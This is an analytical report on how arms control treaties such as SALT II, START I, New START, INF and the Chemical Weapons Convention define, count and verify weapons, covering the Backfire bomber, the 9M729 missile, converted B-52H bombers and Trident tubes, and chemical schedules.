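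New START covered Russia's Avangard glide vehicle, deployed in 2019, because Russia put it on the SS-19, an ICBM already under the treaty. Russia also showed the Avangard to American inspectors. The two countries might have argued longer about whether the treaty applied to a glide vehicle with a purpose-built rocket, or to the non-nuclear kind that the United States was developing.

### Rail-mobile missiles under New START

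The Soviet Union had put some of its SS-24 missiles on trains. START I covered these in detail, defining a rail-mobile launcher as the mechanism that raises and launches the missile, together with the railcar that carries it. New START dropped this definition because neither side had such missiles in service by 2010. Its definition of a mobile launcher refers to a launching mechanism on a "self-propelled device".

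Critics in the United States, including some Republican senators, saw a loophole. A locomotive pulls a railcar, so the railcar is not self-propelled. On their reading, Russia could put ICBMs on trains again and the launchers would not count. They asked why the negotiators had removed words that clearly covered this case.

The Obama administration replied that the limits did not depend on the definition of a mobile launcher. New START counts deployed ICBMs and ICBM launchers in general, and a launcher is any device that a state intends or uses to contain, prepare and launch an ICBM. A railcar that does this is a launcher. The missile on it would be a deployed ICBM, and its warheads would count too. According to the government's analysis of the treaty, the negotiators also wrote the definitions to capture modernised replacements of the systems they limited. When the Senate approved the treaty,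 it recorded the same understanding that rail-mobile missiles would count.

This reply is convincing about the numerical limits. It would be odd for two governments to limit launchers in silos, on trucks and in submarines but deliberately leave those on trains unlimited. The critics had a better point about inspection. START I had rules for where missile trains could be based, how many could be there and how their owner should display them to satellites. New START had no such rules, and the parties would have had to negotiate them in the Bilateral Consultative Commission after the missiles appeared. Russia worked on a new missile train, the Barguzin, but reportedly shelved it in 2017.

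## Range as a criterion for the Backfire bomber and the 9M729 missile

Range determines whether many weapons count under a treaty, but it is much harder to check than the length and diameter that New START used to define a new type of missile. A weapon's range depends on how its owner loads, fuels and flies it, and other governments usually have to estimate that range from photographs and intercepted signals.

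Such estimates caused a dispute in the 1970s over the Tu-22M, a Soviet bomber that NATO called the Backfire, and another in the 2010s over the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the first dispute by leaving the bomber out of their treaties and limiting it separately, but the second ended the INF Treaty.

### What an aircraft's range depends on

The range of an aircraft cruising at a steady speed and efficiency is roughly proportional to the natural logarithm of the ratio of its take-off weight to its landing weight. The difference between the two weights is mostly fuel, so an aircraft that carries more bombs and less fuel doesn't fly as far.

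*The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker 1980), a study by a US Air Force colonel, lists the Backfire's empty weight as 52.1 tonnes and its maximum takeoff weight as 122.5 tonnes. The aircraft could carry up to 68.1 tonnes of fuel and up to 10 tonnes of weapons, but full loads of both would exceed the maximum takeoff weight. The table applies the formula to three loads, assuming that the aircraft takes off at its maximum weight, burns all its fuel and keeps its weapons on board.

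| Weapons | Fuel | Landing weight | Range (lightest load = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 t | 68.1 t | 54.4 t | 100 |
| 7.5 t | 62.9 t | 59.6 t | 89 |
| 10.0 t | 60.4 t | 62.1 t | 84 |

If this aircraft could fly 9,000 km with the lightest load, it could fly just under 8,000 km with 7.5 tonnes. A treaty with a threshold of 8,000 km would cover it if range were measured with the lightest load, but not if it were measured with 7.5 tonnes.

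Range also depends on speed and altitude. The Backfire flew furthest at high altitude and below the speed of sound, but a crew attacking a defended target might fly low or fast, which uses more fuel. A bomber that has to return home can reach less than half as far as one on a one-way mission. Early Backfires had a probe for refuelling in the air, but the Soviet Union had few tankers.

### The American estimates

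American analysts could not see the Backfire's fuel tanks, so they had to estimate its range. The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy* describes how they measured the fuselage in satellite photographs, worked out how much fuel might fit inside, and then made assumptions about the engines and the flight profile.

The earlier estimates of the Backfire's range assumed that fuel filled most of the available space, that the engines were an improved version of those on the Soviet supersonic airliner, and that the aircraft's aerodynamics were the best possible. The CIA dropped these assumptions in a new analysis and estimated a much shorter range. In 1976 the CIA and the State Department put the range at 3,525 to 4,150 nautical miles (about 6,500 to 7,700 km). The Air Force estimated 5,400 nautical miles (about 10,000 km). The figure that became known after the Cold War was about 6,800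 km, near the lower end of the CIA's estimate.

One likely source of error was the estimate of how much fuel the bomber carried. In 1992 the aircraft's designer, Tupolev, issued a fact sheet that gave 54 tonnes, well below the 68.1 tonnes that Croker quotes. By the formula above, a mistake of that size would overstate the range by about 18 percent with the lightest load. Bill Sweetman, a British aviation journalist, had estimated 50 tonnes in the late 1970s from a grainy magazine photograph. He realised that the thin outer wings could hold little fuel and that tanks too far forward would unbalance the aircraft.

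Institutional interests may also have influenced the estimates. An engineer at McDonnell Douglas, which did the analysis for the CIA, told Sweetman that the head of Air Force intelligence, George Keegan, had threatened the company's F-15 fighter contract unless it changed its numbers. This is a second-hand account of one engineer's memory, but Keegan's letters to the CIA show that he argued hard for the longer range estimate.

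All the agencies agreed that the Soviet Union had assigned the Backfire mainly to targets in and around Europe and Asia and to attacks on ships. They disagreed about whether it could also attack the United States without refuelling. The CIA called this capability "marginal", while the Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency called it "significant". With a range of 6,800 km, the aircraft could have reached some American targets on a one-way mission, so the CIA's description seems about right.

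### Why SALT II did not count it

SALT II used range to define ICBMs and long-range cruise missiles, but it gave no range for bombers. In the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1979), a heavy bomber is any of these:

- one of four named types, the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev
- a future type that can do a heavy bomber's mission in a "similar or superior" manner
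- a type equipped for cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 km
- a type equipped for ballistic missiles with a range of more than 600 km

The parties left the Backfire off the list of named types, and it was not a future type because it was already in service. They also left the criteria for "similar or superior" to be agreed later in the treaty's consultative body. But the Backfire would have counted if the Soviet Union had equipped it with long-range cruise missiles.

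The argument over the Backfire had begun at Vladivostok in November 1974, when Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed that each side could have a combined total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers. Their published statement didn't mention bombers. Immediately afterwards, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told reporters that the Backfire wouldn't count toward the limit. After criticism in Washington, he let the American delegation ask for the bomber to be counted.

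In January 1976 Kissinger offered to exempt the Backfires already built if later ones counted. When the Soviet government refused, he proposed a separate limit of 275 until 1982, but the two sides did not agree on that either.

Counting the Backfire would have increased the cuts SALT II required of the Soviet Union by about half. According to the treaty data published by the Federation of American Scientists (1979), the Soviet Union had 2,504 launchers and heavy bombers, of which only 156 were bombers. SALT II would have lowered the ceiling to 2,250 by the end of 1981, so the Soviet Union would have had to remove 254 even without counting the Backfire. It had built about 130 Backfires by mid-1979.

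US officials feared that insisting on limits for the Backfire would reopen a dispute over American aircraft based in Europe and Asia. Soviet negotiators had argued since 1969 that a weapon was strategic if it could strike the other side's homeland, whatever its range, and by that standard these aircraft should count too. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, also cared more about protecting America's cruise missiles than about limiting the Backfire.

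The Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted to count the aircraft because of what it could do, regardless of where the Soviet Union had based it. Their argument had some merit, because a government can change a bomber's mission in a crisis faster than it can build a new bomber. But the Soviet Union already had thousands of missile warheads that could reach the United States. A few bombers on one-way missions would have added little, so counting them was probably not worth losing the treaty.

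### The statement of June 1979

Brezhnev had personally assured Ford that the Backfire would not be used against the United States. He regarded American demands for limits as an insult, so the two governments discussed the aircraft outside the regular negotiations. They settled on a written Soviet statement, which Brezhnev handed to Carter in Vienna on 16 June 1979, two days before the two leaders signed SALT II.

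In the Aerospace Corporation's copy of the treaty documents, the Soviet Union calls the Backfire a medium-range bomber and says it does not intend to let the aircraft operate at intercontinental distances. It promises not to increase the aircraft's "radius of action" enough for it to strike US territory, and says it does not intend to give the bomber that capability by other means, including in-flight refuelling. It also promises not to increase the production rate above "the present rate".

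The statement put no limits on deployment, although American negotiators had sought limits on basing the aircraft in the Arctic and other forward positions, from which it could reach further into North America.

The statement also did not give the present production rate. In February 1979, the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Oral Message to the Soviet Leadership* had asked Moscow to confirm that the rate was no more than 30 aircraft a year, because the Senate would care about the number. In Vienna, Carter asked for this confirmation, and Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko refused. The argument continued into the next day, until Brezhnev confirmed the figure and complained that this was another Soviet concession.

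American analysts could check this promise by counting aircraft in satellite photographs. The CIA's *Backfire Production from 1969 to Mid-1983, USSR* (1983) gives these totals, each for a year ending in mid-July:

| Year | Backfires built |
|---|---|
| 1977–78 | 31 |
| 1978–79 | 22 |
| 1979–80 | 30 |
| 1980–81 | 31 |
| 1981–82 | 31 |
| 1982–83 | 30 |

The Soviet Union built 122 Backfires in the four years after the statement, two more than it had promised. This excess is too small to matter, especially since an aircraft finished a week early could count toward a different year's total. But in the last year before the statement, it had built only 22. If "the present rate" meant that year's output, production then rose by more than a third, and the figure Carter fought for permitted the increase.

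The promise about range was much harder to check because the statement gave no figure for the aircraft's existing radius and no way to measure it. By 1979 the Soviet Union was building a new version, the Backfire C, with a different nose and air intakes, and the United States would have had to estimate its range in much the same way as before. In August 1979 the White House told the Senate that any significant increase in the aircraft's range or payload would be inconsistent with the Soviet assurances. According to Croker, the Soviet government replied that American interpretations did not bind it.

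The statement was separate from the treaty. Carter said he regarded the statement's commitments as essential to the obligations under SALT II, but this did not satisfy the treaty's opponents, and the Backfire remained one of their most popular arguments against it.

### START I's 8,000 km line

START I set a numerical range threshold for bombers. It listed the existing heavy bombers by name, again without the Backfire. Every aircraft of a new type counted as a heavy bomber if any one of them had a range of more than 8,000 km or was equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, defined as those with a range of more than 600 km.

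The treaty also specified how to calculate an aircraft's range. As the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* sets out, the aircraft:

- carries 7,500 kg of weapons
- starts with its internal and external fuel tanks full
- does not refuel in flight
- flies in the way that uses the least fuel per kilometre
- lands with no more than 5 percent of its fuel capacity left

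The distance covered while climbing and descending counts too. This definition stops an owner from getting a short range by choosing an unusually heavy load or a wasteful route. But it gives the other side no way to measure fuel consumption, so on its own it would not have settled the argument between the CIA and the Air Force. Assuming similar loads, the Backfire would have been below START I's threshold by the CIA's estimate and well above it by the Air Force's.

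The negotiators therefore added a test of size. A new bomber counted as heavy if its area, seen from directly above, was more than 310 square metres, unless its owner satisfied the other side that it had neither the range nor the cruise missiles that would make it heavy. A satellite could measure this area, and the burden of proof fell on the owner, who knew the aircraft's real performance. The negotiators chose 310 square metres to cover new bombers of about the Backfire's size, so these faced a stricter rule than the existing Backfire did.

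On 31 July 1991, the day it signed START I, the Soviet Union declared again that it would not give its existing Backfires intercontinental capability, including by in-flight refuelling. It also limited their number, and the limits are usually reported as 300 in the air force and 200 in the navy. The declaration was a political commitment, unlike the legally binding statement on coastal defence forces the month before.

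The separate naval figure prevented the Soviet Union from avoiding the air force limit by transferring bombers to the navy. But the two figures together were slightly higher than the total number of Backfires built, which was just under 500 when production ended in 1993. The declaration therefore limited future growth of the force without requiring any cuts.

### The 9M729

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km, but allowed missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. It defined a cruise missile's range, much as SALT II had, as the greatest distance the missile could fly in its standard design mode before running out of fuel.

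Test flights give only partial evidence of this distance. A 700 km flight shows that a missile can exceed 500 km, but a 300 km flight does not show that the missile is legal, because it may have had plenty of fuel left.

The treaty also had an exception for testing, so a long flight from a launcher on land was not necessarily a violation. A state could launch a cruise missile intended for ships or aircraft to any distance from a fixed launcher on land, if it used the launcher only for tests and the launcher looked different from those for ground-launched missiles.

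The United States raised its concerns with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in July 2014. It later identified the missile as the 9M729. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained that Russia had first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to a distance well over 500 km, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Either test might have been legal by itself, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile ground-launched missile with a prohibited range.

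This argument depended on both tests involving the same missile. Coats did not publish flight data or photographs that would let outsiders check this, presumably to protect intelligence sources. NATO's members nevertheless supported the accusation in December 2018, and the Dutch government said it had confirmed the violation independently.

Russia at first said it did not know which missile the United States meant. After the Americans named it, Russia acknowledged the 9M729 but denied that its range was illegal. On 23 January 2019 the Russian military showed journalists and foreign military attachés the missile's launch canister and a launcher. General Mikhail Matveevsky said the 9M729 had a maximum range of 480 km, which was 10 km less than that of the older 9M728 because the 9M729 had a heavier warhead.

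The United States and many of its allies did not attend, saying that a static display could not establish the missile's range. They were right, because visitors could see the size of the canister but not how much fuel the missile inside could hold or how quickly its engine burned it. But the US government had not published any evidence that would let the public reject the Russian figure.

Russia also accused the United States of violations, including placing launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles as well as missile interceptors. The United States denied the accusations and demanded that Russia destroy the 9M729. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

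In October 2025, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that Russia had used the 9M729 against Ukraine. Another senior Ukrainian official, whom Reuters did not name, said that Russia had fired it 23 times since August. A Ukrainian military source told Reuters that one had flown more than 1,200 km. If so, the missile's range was at least two and a half times the 480 km Russia had declared. These reports come from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, and Russia could have modified the missile after 2019, but the reported flight makes Russia's claim even harder to believe.

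### Why only the Backfire dispute was settled

SALT II and START I set ceilings, so the parties could leave the Backfire out of them and agree on a separate number for it. The INF Treaty set a limit of zero, so letting Russia keep, say, 50 of its 9M729 missiles would have required amending the treaty and would have given up its main achievement.

The Soviet Union also acknowledged the Backfire and kept it on airfields where satellites could see it. The two sides never agreed on its range, but they could limit production, which the United States could count. A limit on 9M729 launchers would have been harder to check from the air, because the launchers were mobile and Russia could hide them in garages or forests.

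Better measuring equipment would not have been enough to save the INF Treaty. The SS-25 dispute had required precise data on two missiles because SALT II set a margin of 5 percent. With the 9M729, the United States alleged a range far above the limit, so a rough look at the missile's fuel tank and engine might have shown who was right. But the INF Treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and its consultative body could not order new ones without Russia's agreement. The treaty also lacked a size test like the one START I had for bombers. Such a test could have required Russia to prove that a missile large enough to fly more than 500 km could not do so.

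## Bombers and submarine launch tubes converted under the START treaties

The United States and Russia agreed that a B-52H bomber and a Trident submarine's launch tube were strategic weapons, but disagreed about what the owner had to do to one before it stopped counting. To meet New START's limits, the United States altered some of its B-52Hs and launch tubes so that they could no longer use nuclear weapons, and left them out of its totals. In 2018 Russia said publicly that it could not confirm that the alterations had worked. SALT II and START I had set stricter tests for when a converted weapon stopped counting.

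### Visible differences in SALT II

SALT II counted every aircraft of a listed type, such as the B-52, as a heavy bomber, even if its owner used it for something else. The treaty excluded a version of a listed type only if it had "functionally related observable differences". These were features, detectable by satellites and other remote surveillance, that showed the aircraft could not do a heavy bomber's job.

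A conversion had to leave the bomber unable to drop bombs, and the change had to be visible to satellites. Replacing the bomb-bay doors with solid metal would probably have met both conditions. A satellite could see new paint, but a repainted bomber can still drop bombs. Removing the wiring that releases the bombs would disarm the aircraft, but a satellite could not see that change.

The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev bombers, which NATO called Bisons, as tankers. They were equal in number to about a fifth of its declared heavy bombers. SALT II, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, gave the Soviet Union six months from entry into force to give the tankers observable differences showing that they could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. The treaty never entered into force, so the six-month period never began.

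The treaty used a weaker test to separate bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles from those that did not. For the B-52 and the other listed types, the difference only had to be visible from outside. The US Air Force therefore fitted curved fairings to the wing roots of the B-52Gs that carried these missiles. The fairings did not affect what the aircraft could carry, so Soviet analysts could learn from them only which bombers the Americans said carried the missiles.

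Each side also got exemptions without having to add any new visible difference to the equipment. The parties declared the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft derived from the Tupolev-95 bomber, to be a different type in its "current configuration". They also exempted 177 old missile launchers that the United States had only partly dismantled.

### Destruction and conversion under START I

Under START I, the usual way to remove a bomber from the count was to destroy it. The owner had to cut off the tail, separate the wings and cut the fuselage in two. This procedure did not fit the American B-2, then in development, because it had no tail. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the treaty's conversion rules, the parties agreed not to eliminate any tailless bomber until their consultative body had settled on a procedure.

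A country that wanted to keep a bomber could convert it to non-nuclear use. According to the Congressional Research Service, it had to modify all the weapons bays and remove or modify the external attachment joints for nuclear weapons. The country chose the features that would distinguish the converted aircraft, and the other side could challenge them in the consultative body. A separate cap limited each side to 75 converted bombers, including training aircraft and "former heavy bombers" that had been turned into tankers, reconnaissance aircraft or radar jammers.

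Three Soviet Bisons did not fit any of these categories. The Soviet Union had rebuilt them to carry oversized cargo, such as parts of its space shuttle, on top of the fuselage. The parties agreed to leave these three aircraft out of the treaty's totals and to treat every other Bison as a former heavy bomber, so the exemption could not be used to hide a fourth aircraft. A specific exemption was sensible because such aircraft were too rare to need a general rule.

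START I had stricter rules for submarines. To remove launch tubes from the count, the owner had to cut the whole missile section out of the hull, which in practice meant destroying the submarine. The United States rebuilt four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles but kept their missile sections, so each still counted as carrying 24 ballistic missiles with eight warheads per missile. The official totals therefore included 96 launchers and 768 warheads for the four submarines, although they carried no ballistic missiles.

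### New START's looser procedures

New START made it much easier to take equipment out of the count. An owner could convert a launcher or a heavy bomber by "rendering" it "incapable of employing" ballistic missiles or nuclear weapons, and had to do so in a way that let the other party "confirm the results". The process had four steps:

- The owner notified the other side of the procedure, which could be one the treaty listed or one the owner had devised.
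- If the other side had questions about a new procedure, the two discussed it in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the owner could demonstrate it with drawings and photographs.
- The owner put the first converted item of each type on display, so that inspectors could learn how to recognise the others.
- Each converted bomber or submarine was then open to inspection for 30 days. The bomber could not fly during that time.

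The owner did not have to wait for the other side to agree, and the other side had no right to reject a procedure. The CFE Treaty's rule for disarmed trainers was stricter.

The treaty listed two procedures for converting submarine launch tubes. The owner could make a tube too short or too narrow for its smallest missile, or remove critical components, and it could also devise a procedure of its own. A steel ring welded inside the tube might have counted as the first procedure and would have been hard to remove, but the treaty let the owner take out components instead, which was cheaper.

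Russia had wanted cheaper procedures too. *New START controversies* (2018), by Podvig, an independent analyst of Russia's nuclear forces, attributes New START's lack of specific procedures partly to Russia's complaints about the cost of those in START I. Russia benefited when it retired the trucks that carried its mobile missiles. START I had required Russia to shorten the chassis by 0.78 metres. Under New START, Russia still had to cut off the launching equipment, but it could keep the chassis whole and repaint it if the chassis stayed at a declared site.

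### What the United States changed

The United States had stopped equipping its B-1B bombers for nuclear weapons, but they still counted under START I because it had not finished converting them by that treaty's rules. The Air Force says it welded a metal sleeve into an attachment point for each external pylon, so that the pylons for nuclear cruise missiles no longer fitted, and removed the cable connectors in the weapons bays that carried the arming signal to nuclear weapons. An agreed statement signed with New START named the B-1B and provided for an exhibition in the treaty's first year. The bombers would stop counting once the Air Force had converted all of them.

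Another agreed statement covered the four cruise missile submarines. The United States had to show Russia within three years that the submarines' tubes could not launch ballistic missiles. Russia could then check again up to six times during the treaty's original ten-year term, but at most twice per submarine.

The Air Force converted only part of its B-52H fleet, starting in 2015. The Congressional Research Service found no public description of the changes and assumed that they stopped the aircraft from carrying nuclear cruise missiles. It counts 30 converted aircraft, all in operational use, while Russia counts 41. The other 11 were probably in long-term storage. The converted aircraft reportedly have small extra fins so that satellites can tell them apart from unconverted ones. If so, the fins, like the fairings of the SALT II period, show which aircraft the United States has converted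 but not whether the conversion works.

The Navy disabled four of the 24 tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, 56 in all. Podvig understands that the Navy removed the gas generators, which push the missile out of the tube, and bolted the covers shut. The other 20 tubes on each submarine still worked. New START expressly allowed converted and unconverted tubes on the same submarine, as long as the United States exhibited one of each to show the difference.

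| Equipment | Change | Number that left the count | Checks available to Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-1B bombers | Pylon attachments blocked, arming connectors removed | Whole fleet, more than 60 | Exhibition in the first year, then inspections |
| Tubes on cruise missile submarines | Rebuilt for conventional cruise missiles | 96 | Exhibition, then up to six further checks |
| B-52H bombers | Not described publicly | 30 in operational use, or 41 by Russia's count | Exhibition of the first aircraft, then inspections |
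| Tubes on Trident submarines | Gas generators removed, covers bolted | 56 | Exhibition of both kinds of tube, then inspections |

In April 2014 the United States had 886 launchers and bombers, according to The Moscow Times (2014), and the treaty allowed 800. The total consisted of 454 missile silos, 336 submarine tubes and 96 bombers. Converting the 56 tubes and the 30 operational B-52Hs would remove exactly 86 from the count, so the United States could reach the limit without scrapping another silo, submarine or bomber.

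### Russia's objection

Both countries announced on 5 February 2018, the deadline, that they had met the limits. The state news agency TASS reported that the Russian Foreign Ministry complained the same day that some of the American reductions were conversions it could not verify. The ministry later specified 56 Trident launchers and 41 B-52Hs. According to TASS (2018), it said "We cannot verify that" in October about the latest American totals.

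The United States had reported a total of 800, exactly the limit, so even one invalid conversion would have put it over. If all 97 disputed items counted, its total would have been 897.

Russia had access to inspections. The Arms Control Association noted that by February 2018 the two countries had carried out 252 inspections, all that the treaty allowed in its first seven years. The problem was that the changes to the tubes appeared reversible. According to Podvig, the United States replied that the treaty did not explicitly require conversions to be irreversible. Russia could also use inspections to check that the tubes stayed disabled while the treaty was in force.

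Podvig at first thought that Russia probably had a point, because its right to confirm the results would mean little if it had no say in whether the procedure worked. He suggested that the Americans pour concrete into the tubes. When a reader objected that this would affect the submarine's buoyancy, Podvig answered that the Americans need not fill the whole tube. He then looked again at the list of procedures and decided that Russia's case was weaker than he had thought, since the owner could choose any procedure on the list and removing a gas generator seemed to qualify.

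The American interpretation fits the text better. But the treaty's reference to critical components was vague, and the same reader pointed out that the tubes for one Russian missile, the SS-N-23, have no gas generators. Russia would have had to remove something else to disable those tubes, and the Americans might have asked the same questions.

The Bilateral Consultative Commission does not appear to have settled any of this. It had met 14 times by the deadline and held its nineteenth session in October 2021, but neither government announced an agreement on the conversions. Podvig heard that in 2017 the two governments considered a joint statement that they "agreed to disagree" but did not issue one. In 2018 a senior Russian official, Vladimir Ermakov, said the two sides could discuss extending the treaty only once the United States fully complied with it. Russia agreed to the extension in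 2021 even though the dispute was still open. It evidently valued the limits on the remaining American forces more than a ruling on 97 disabled items.

Russia did not make the same complaint about the B-1B or the cruise missile submarines, although the United States could presumably restore those too. One likely reason is that the negotiators had dealt with both by name before signing, whereas the B-52H had no agreed statement of its own. The negotiators had also agreed that converted and working tubes could share a submarine, but left the method of conversion to the owner.

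### The training silos

Russia's other complaint was about four silos the Air Force used for training at its three missile bases. Under START I, the United States had reported them as "silo training launchers". New START kept that term, which it defined as a full-scale silo launcher for training, but the United States now called the four "training silos" and did not report them. Russia said that the treaty had no category called "training silos" and that the name change was arbitrary.

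The Americans argued that these silos were replicas that could not launch a missile. Podvig largely agreed, because he took "full-scale" to imply the ability to launch. But the term ordinarily refers only to size, so a replica can be full-scale. The Americans have a better argument in the word "launcher", because a replica that nobody uses or intends to use for launching missiles does not meet New START's definition of a launcher.

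Even so, the United States had counted the same silos under the previous treaty, so it owed Russia an explanation. START I had dealt with similar objects more carefully. It allowed up to four engineering models of silos at a repair facility in Utah, listed them as a separate category, and applied the limit on training launchers to them. A similar statement in New START would have prevented the argument. Podvig thought the United States could easily resolve the question by showing the Russians a silo, since one of the bases had once offered the public a tour of its silo.

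Adding the four silos to the 97 conversions would bring the American total to 901.

### What "rendered incapable" can mean

The United States built these bombers and submarines, so it has the skill to reverse almost any change that leaves them in service. Conversion would have been pointless if "incapable" meant that nobody could ever restore the item, because the owner would then have had to destroy it, and New START had a separate procedure for that, called elimination.

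Under New START, a tube could count as a launcher even if it was unable to launch a missile at the time. An empty tube on a submarine in dry dock, for example, counted as a non-deployed launcher. Podvig argued that the disabled Trident tubes belonged in this category, because the Navy could replace the gas generators, unbolt the covers and load missiles.

A more workable test is whether the other side would probably discover the reversal before it made a military difference. That depends on how long the reversal takes, how visible it is and how often inspectors come. New START did not quantify the effort needed to reverse a conversion, although even the CFE Treaty's modest rule for the MT-LB carrier had specified at least six welds for the ammunition racks.

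The two governments do not seem to have published estimates of the time or cost of reversal, but the parts involved give some idea. The Trident tubes were probably the quickest to restore. The Navy already had gas generators, missiles and trained crews for the 20 working tubes on each submarine, so the work might have taken weeks per submarine. The Air Force still had equipment and crews for its nuclear-capable B-52Hs, but it would have had to rewire and test each converted aircraft. The B-1B would have taken longest because the whole fleet had lost its nuclear role. The Air Force would have had to remove the welded sleeves, refit the connectors, and train crews for a mission that no B-1B unit still had.

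### The chance of getting caught

Inspectors would have had a good chance of detecting a large-scale reversal. Suppose Russia inspected four of the 14 Trident submarines in a year, chosen at random, and each inspection would reveal any restored tube. If the United States had secretly restored the tubes on two submarines, the chance that all four inspections would miss them is 12/14 × 11/13 × 10/12 × 9/11, or about 49 percent. The table gives the chance of detection for other numbers of submarines, assuming eight warheads on each added missile.

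| Submarines restored | Tubes | Warheads added | Chance of detection in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 32 | 29% |
| 2 | 8 | 64 | 51% |
| 4 | 16 | 128 | 79% |
| 7 | 28 | 224 | 97% |

The real odds of detection would have been lower, because some submarines were always at sea and Russia also had to use its inspections on silos and bombers. But the odds would still have risen with the number of restored tubes. A violation small enough to go unnoticed would have added perhaps 32 warheads to a permitted force of 1,550.

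The United States also had easier ways to cheat than restoring disabled tubes. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty* counts 212 Trident missiles in the 280 remaining tubes. The other 68 tubes were empty, although many were on submarines in refit. The United States had 1,393 deployed warheads in September 2017, of which about 400 were on land-based missiles and about 50 were attributed to bombers. That leaves roughly 940 on the 212 Tridents, or between four and five each, when each could carry eight. Fully loading those missiles would have added about 750 warheads, compared with 448 from restoring all 56 disabled tubes.

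Podvig similarly wrote that the disputed tubes did not matter much, because the Americans could add many warheads with or without them. Russia's objection was therefore more convincing as a complaint about procedure than as a warning of a military threat.

### After inspections stopped

The American reply relied on Russia's right to inspect the tubes. The two governments suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) says that Russia had refused since 2022 to facilitate American inspections or convene the Bilateral Consultative Commission. Without inspections, Russia could still use satellites to look for fins on a B-52H, but it could not see whether a submarine's gas generators had been put back.

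New START's expiry in February 2026 also removed the legal barrier to reversing the conversions. A week earlier, *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) singled out the converted B-52Hs as a particular danger of letting the treaty lapse. The Federation of American Scientists expects distrust and worst-case planning on both sides, since each can add warheads to its existing missiles relatively quickly. The United States no longer has to hide a reversal, so inspections that might have caught one no longer deter it. The remaining obstacles are the time, money and workshop space the work would take, and New START's conversion procedures added little to any of them.

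## Chemical weapons defined by purpose and by list

Negotiators could define tanks and missiles by weight, calibre or length because these weapons have few uses outside an army. Toxic chemicals are harder to define this way because factories make many of them by the thousands of tonnes for plastics, pesticides and medicines, and armies have used some of the same chemicals to kill people. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore bans toxic chemicals based on what their owner intends to do with them, and uses three lists, called schedules, to determine which chemicals bring special reporting and inspection duties.

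### The purpose test

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals and their precursors, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if the types and quantities of chemicals are consistent with those purposes. This rule is called the general purpose criterion.

A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill people or animals, incapacitate them for a time or harm them permanently through its action on life processes. A precursor is any chemical that takes part in a reaction at any stage of making a toxic one. These definitions take in much of what the chemical industry makes, so a great deal depends on the permitted purposes:

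- peaceful purposes, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals, such as testing gas masks
- military uses that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare, such as burning a poisonous rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner has a permitted purpose for it, so a government can't escape the ban by inventing a new poison. The CFE Treaty takes the opposite approach and limits a vehicle only if it fits a description.

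The condition on types and quantities gives other governments something to check besides the owner's stated intentions. If a government says it needs a nerve agent to test gas masks, a few hundred grams would be consistent with that, but 50 tonnes would not. The check is weaker for common industrial chemicals, because a plastics company can have good reasons to keep thousands of tonnes. A purpose test for AI chips would have the same weakness.

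Article II also covers munitions designed to release toxic chemicals, and equipment designed for use with those munitions. Each counts as a chemical weapon on its own, so an empty gas shell is a chemical weapon even if its owner has no gas.

Chlorine is not on any of the schedules, and waterworks legally use it as a disinfectant. The German army released it as a weapon at Ypres in 1915, and anyone who fills a bomb with it today has made a chemical weapon. More recently, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, Britain and four other states say that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in frogs. Epibatidine is not on the schedules either. Russia denies poisoning him, but it can't argue that the Convention doesn't cover the substance.

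### What the schedules decide

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, which contains the schedules, states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". It also gives the criteria for putting a chemical on each one:

- Schedule 1 is for chemicals that have little or no peaceful use and that states have developed or used as weapons, or that pose a high risk for another reason, such as a close resemblance to a chemical already on the list. Sarin is one.
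- Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities.
- Schedule 3 is for chemicals that have served as weapons, or that could do so or help to make them, but that industry may produce in large quantities. Phosgene, a gas of the First World War that manufacturers now use to make plastics, is an example.

These criteria include no numerical thresholds, and the parties only have to take them into account. For instance, no particular lethal dose puts a chemical on Schedule 1. This makes it hard to design a chemical that falls just outside a schedule's criteria, but it also means a new chemical stays off the list until the parties agree to add it.

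The strictest rules apply to Schedule 1 chemicals. A state may have no more than one tonne of them in total for permitted purposes, and it must declare every facility that makes them, unless the facility makes only small laboratory amounts. It must also give 180 days' notice before a new facility starts work. The OPCW (2020) reminded members of this requirement after they added new nerve agents to Schedule 1 in 2019.

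For other chemicals, the duties depend on annual quantities. The thresholds below are from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

| Chemicals | Activity that counts | Declaration above | Inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk | Making, processing or consuming | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, others | Making, processing or consuming | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
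| Schedule 2, part B | Making, processing or consuming | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Making | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
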